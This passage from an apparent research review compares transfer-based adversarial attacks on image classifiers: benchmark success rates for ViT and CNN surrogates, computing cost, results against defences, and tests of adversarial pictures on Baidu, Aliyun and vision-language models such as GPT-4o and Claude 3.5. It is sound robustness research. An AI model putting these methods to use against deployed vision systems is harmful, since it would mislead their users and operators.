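The Architecture-oriented Transferable Attacking framework, another attack built for transformers, transfers poorly between them. It perturbs uncertain attention and sensitive embeddings. It fools the ViT surrogate on 99.9% of images but PiT, Visformer and Swin on an average of only 12.5%, slightly less than the 13.9% that plain I-FGSM reaches on the same three models from a ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list the attack among those with strong transfer between transformers. The low result seems at least as likely to come from a faulty implementation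 or unsuitable settings as from a real failure of the method.

### Rankings that change from one test to another

Ren and colleagues found that Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR) beat TGR on both CNNs and transformers, but in the benchmark it beats TGR only on CNNs. Four of the undefended target architectures appear in both tests, so we can see which attack's results changed. The figures are success rates in per cent, with a ViT as the surrogate.

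| Target | TGR, Ren and colleagues | TGR, benchmark | FPR, Ren and colleagues | FPR, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 | 83.6 |
| PiT | 63.8 | 61.3 | 73.0 | 54.6 |
| Visformer | 69.9 | 69.2 | 78.3 | 66.9 |
| Swin | 81.1 | 75.1 | 88.5 | 71.0 |

TGR does about equally well in both tests, except on Swin. FPR loses 11 to 18 points on the three transformers, which accounts for most of the reversal. The drop may be due to the layers FPR modifies. Ren and colleagues chose them for their own copy of ViT-Base, and the attack is sensitive to this choice, so a different set of ViT weights might need different layers. The two implementations could also differ in some other way.

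The redundancy attack averages 85.0% over the seven unseen, undefended models in the benchmark, the same as in its own paper. Its lead over TGR shrinks from 20.8 points in that paper to 16.2 in the benchmark because TGR does better there. Liu and colleagues studied the attack's settings on the same eight models, so the benchmark is not an independent test of those settings. The results against defences are a somewhat better check, and there the attack still leads Adaptive Token Tuning, its closest competitor in the table, by 12.7 points.

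The benchmark does not include Gradient Normalization Scaling (GNS) or COGO. Ren and colleagues compared GNS with TGR on four surrogates, averaging over 12 or 13 unseen models, depending on the surrogate. GNS was slightly ahead on ViT-Base (77.3% to 76.9%) and CaiT-S (85.3% to 84.5%), but behind on PiT-T (63.5% to 66.6%) and DeiT-B (85.4% to 87.2%). This fits the earlier finding that the two methods transfer about equally well despite their opposite premises. The closest direct comparison for COGO is still Gao and colleagues' own test against GNS with High-Frequency Adaptation.

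The choice of targets also affects the results. PiT, Visformer and Swin all borrow from CNN design, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well attacks on a ViT transfer to another plain transformer. In Ren and colleagues' tests, TGR fooled DeiT-Tiny, a plain transformer, on 94.4% of images and PiT on 63.8%. DeiT-Tiny may be easier to fool because it is very small, but including plain transformers among the targets would probably still raise the measured transfer between transformers.

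### Attacks designed around image regions

Attacks that use a ResNet-50 surrogate also test the claim about model-specific regions. The Alignment Network Attack uses masks and a small extra network to make the surrogate focus on critical regions of the image. If attacks fail to transfer mainly because the surrogate relies on the wrong regions, this should improve transfer.

The next table gives success rates in per cent for that attack and several others in the benchmark. The last row uses all four CNNs as surrogates, so it has no result for unseen CNNs.

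| Attack | Unseen CNNs | Transformers | Defences | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain momentum | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 38.3 |
| Alignment Network Attack | 51.1 | 22.1 | 31.0 | 38.2 |
| Learnable patch-wise masks | 51.3 | 25.7 | 32.1 | 39.7 |
| MaskBlock | 55.3 | 28.3 | 32.8 | 41.8 |
| Block shuffle and rotation | 94.4 | 77.1 | 54.3 | 74.0 |
| DeCoWA (bending the picture) | 96.9 | 70.5 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
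| Momentum on four CNNs | – | 54.4 | 50.4 | 66.8 |

The Alignment Network Attack does no better than plain momentum overall. It gains 1.5 points on unseen CNNs and loses a little on transformers and defences. Its network may have failed to change which image regions the surrogate relies on, or may have shifted that reliance to regions that matter mainly to the ResNet-50. Measuring which regions of clean images the surrogate relies on before and after alignment would distinguish these cases from a failure of the idea itself. Without that measurement, one weak implementation doesn't refute the claim about regions.

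The benchmark also includes Wei and Zhao's learnable masks, which drop patches that are supposed to matter only to the surrogate. The masks add 1.7 points on unseen CNNs and 2.9 on transformers. In Wei and Zhao's tests with an Inception v3 surrogate, they added an average of 12.4 points to the momentum attack on ordinary models. MaskBlock, which hides each diagonal block in turn whether or not it is model-specific, does slightly better than the learned masks. But MaskBlock also combines several gradients per step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of which regions are hidden.

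Learnable masks also need extra models to simulate the targets. A plain momentum attack that uses four CNNs as surrogates fools the transformers on 54.4% of images, more than twice the rate for learnable masks. The two attacks may not have used the same models, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that an attacker with several models should attack them directly rather than use them to learn masks.

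Bending a picture or shuffling its blocks works far better than any of these masks. Wang and colleagues suggest that bending works because it imitates how different models focus on different regions. But both attacks also vary the picture much more than masking does, and the benchmark can't separate the two effects.

Targeted attacks give more support to the idea that covering many regions helps. In the benchmark's targeted tests, which run for 300 steps, the Everywhere Attack succeeds on 60.5% of pictures against unseen CNNs and 49.1% against transformers, compared with 19.2% and 30.9% for DeCoWA. Wang and colleagues credit the Everywhere Attack's broad coverage. But L2T, which searches for good combinations of picture transformations, reaches 82.8% and 73.7% without any special mechanism for covering regions.

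### Retrained surrogates and additional models

The best model-related attacks that use a ResNet-50 as the surrogate change its weights. Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT), which averages 74.4%, adjusts them during the attack to make the model smoother and find flatter maxima of the loss. The Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) fine-tunes the network before the attack so that its gradients better match the distribution of images in each class. It averages 86.4%, with 96.5% on unseen CNNs, 82.0% on transformers and 82.3% on defences.

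These results show that attacks built on a CNN surrogate can transfer well to transformers without any change to the surrogate's architecture. Fine-tuning, like robust training, may change which image regions the network uses, so the results do not rule out that image regions matter. Not all retraining helps this much. Four other attacks that train their own surrogates average between 46.8% and 58.3%.

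Some methods also use another model during fine-tuning. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes a surrogate so that its predictions move closer to those of an independently trained "witness" model. In the benchmark, this method reaches 90.6% on unseen CNNs but 59.2% on transformers. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) also uses a witness model and reports that alignment improves transfer between architectures but doesn't remove the gap between them.

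A fair baseline for these methods would attack the original surrogate and the witness together, so that both attackers have access to the same models. Fine-tuning takes less computation per image when the attacker alters more images, because one fine-tuned surrogate can be used for all of them.

### Computing time and other unequal conditions

An attack with ten steps may compute ten gradients or two thousand, depending on how many altered copies of the picture it uses at each step. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, measured how much computation this takes on one type of graphics card. Their own attack distorts the picture as if the camera had moved. The table shows average success rates in per cent against eight undefended models, including the ResNet-50 surrogate.

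| Attack | Copies per step | Seconds per picture | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shuffle and rotation | 20 | 0.73 | 77.1 |
| Perspective-Invariant Attack | 20 | 0.74 | 82.9 |
| SID (resizing and local mixing) | 20 | 1.22 | 82.2 |
| OPS | 200 | 6.31 | 93.2 |
| L2T | up to 225 | 8.13 | 90.9 |

OPS, which averages gradients over many transformations and random perturbations, also has the highest untargeted average in the benchmark, at 91.2%. It scores about 10 points higher than the Perspective-Invariant Attack in this test but takes more than eight times as long. Running the Perspective-Invariant Attack with 200 copies would show how much of the gain comes from the OPS method and how much from extra computation.

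*SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) reviews 164 black-box attacks and recommends comparing transfer attacks by running time rather than number of steps, so that a fast attack can use the time it saves for more steps. It also finds that new attacks often fail to beat earlier ones once the earlier ones are given the same information. Comparing the attacks on ViTs by running time would mean giving TGR as much time as the redundancy attack, which trains extra tokens for each picture and averages several copies of the MLPs. More time would not necessarily make TGR transfer as well, because extra steps can also increase overfitting.

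Wang and colleagues also found that a new attack can look like progress if researchers compare it only with weak baselines. Variance tuning, an earlier method of steadying the gradient, averages 52.7% in the benchmark, while several newer gradient-based attacks stay below 40%.

They also advise against ranking attacks from different categories, because attackers can combine them. Ren and colleagues tested combinations with ViT-Base as the surrogate and five copies per step. Adding block shuffle and rotation to FPR raised the success rate against CNNs from 83.8% to 89.9%, but barely changed it against transformers (84.7% to 84.8%). Adding variance tuning slightly reduced both rates. The attack that works best alone may therefore not be the best one to use in a combination.

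Two tests with the same stated budget can give different results. The block shuffle and rotation attack, run on a ResNet-50, fooled PiT on 79.9% of pictures in the benchmark but on 60.7% in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Both used ten steps, a budget of 16 and the same standard set of 1,000 pictures. Randomness in the attack can't explain the 19-point gap, because its results on PiT had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points over five runs. The tests used different image sizes and slightly different step sizes, and their models may have had different weights.

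Weights are a serious candidate because torchvision, a widely used software library, has released new ResNet weights trained with stronger augmentation. Wang and colleagues recommend using these weights and saving adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing them. These files store whole pixel values, so 121.6 becomes 122, and an attack that depends on such small differences may lose some of its effect.

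### Strong defences

Success rates against defences can be misleading because the benchmark counts any wrong label as a success. The benchmark's adversarially trained model mislabels 39.7% of the pictures after I-FGSM from a ResNet-50, while the same attack fools an undefended ViT on only 7.5%. The adversarially trained model's error rate is at least 38.4% in every untargeted test, and it probably makes most of these errors on clean pictures too.

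On the adversarially trained model, the ViT-surrogate attacks in the earlier table all score between 42.9% and 46.4%. The redundancy attack scores 44.5%, slightly less than TGR. The redundancy attack's large lead in the defence column comes mainly from defences that clean the image first, such as DiffPure, against which it scores 57.4% and TGR scores 34.0%. DRA is a clearer exception because it raises the adversarially trained model's error rate to 70.8%, well above what the model's mistakes on unmodified images are likely to explain.

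*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used a stricter test, with 5,000 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 4, and counted a success only when the attack changed the model's answer. The strongest transfer attack it tested, which samples several surrogates by training with a high learning rate, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.1% of pictures. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, ten transfer attacks succeeded on 1.0% to 2.9%. Against Swin-L, the most robust model in the study, none succeeded on more than 1.2%.

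Running the momentum attack for five times as many steps raised its success against the robust ResNet-50 only from 10.5% to 12.7%, in a test that seems to have used a larger budget. The study didn't test any of the attacks designed specifically for ViTs, so its results can't be used to rank them. The figures do show how much a conclusion about transfer depends on the budget, the target and the definition of success.

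Djilani and colleagues then replaced the ordinary surrogate with a robust one. The ghost network attack's success rate against Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%, but its success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 49.4% to 18.0%. This fall conflicts with *Defense That Attacks*, where robust CNN surrogates also did better against ordinary targets. The difference in perturbation budgets may explain the conflict. *Defense That Attacks* used a budget of 16, while Djilani and colleagues used 4, which may be too small for the perturbations produced with a very robust surrogate to work.

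### Commercial services

Ren and colleagues also sent adversarial pictures to image classifiers run by Baidu and Aliyun. They used 50 pictures that the services had classified correctly, and ViT-Base as the surrogate.

| Attack | Baidu | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|
| Token Gradient Regularization | 78% | 78% |
| Gradient Normalization Scaling | 76% | 74% |
| Forward Propagation Refinement | 86% | 80% |

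All three attacks succeeded on most pictures, even with unknown models. The sample of 50 pictures is too small to rank the attacks. On Aliyun, FPR beat TGR by one picture, or two percentage points, while the standard error for a success rate near 80% is almost 6 points.

Liang and colleagues tested 100 images on the vision-language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-VL, which newer versions have since replaced. They first asked each model whether the true label matched the image, and counted "No" as a successful attack. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, their attack combined with SID succeeded on 50% of images for GPT-4o, 59% for Claude 3.5 and 89% for Qwen2-VL.

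They then asked each model to name the main object, and Claude 3.5 judged whether the answer matched the label or a synonym. The rates became 67%, 79% and 79%. Some of these successes might not be caused by the attack. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, for example, so a model that correctly answers "a dog" could be marked wrong if the label is a breed. Asking the same question about the clean pictures would show how many of the errors the perturbation caused.
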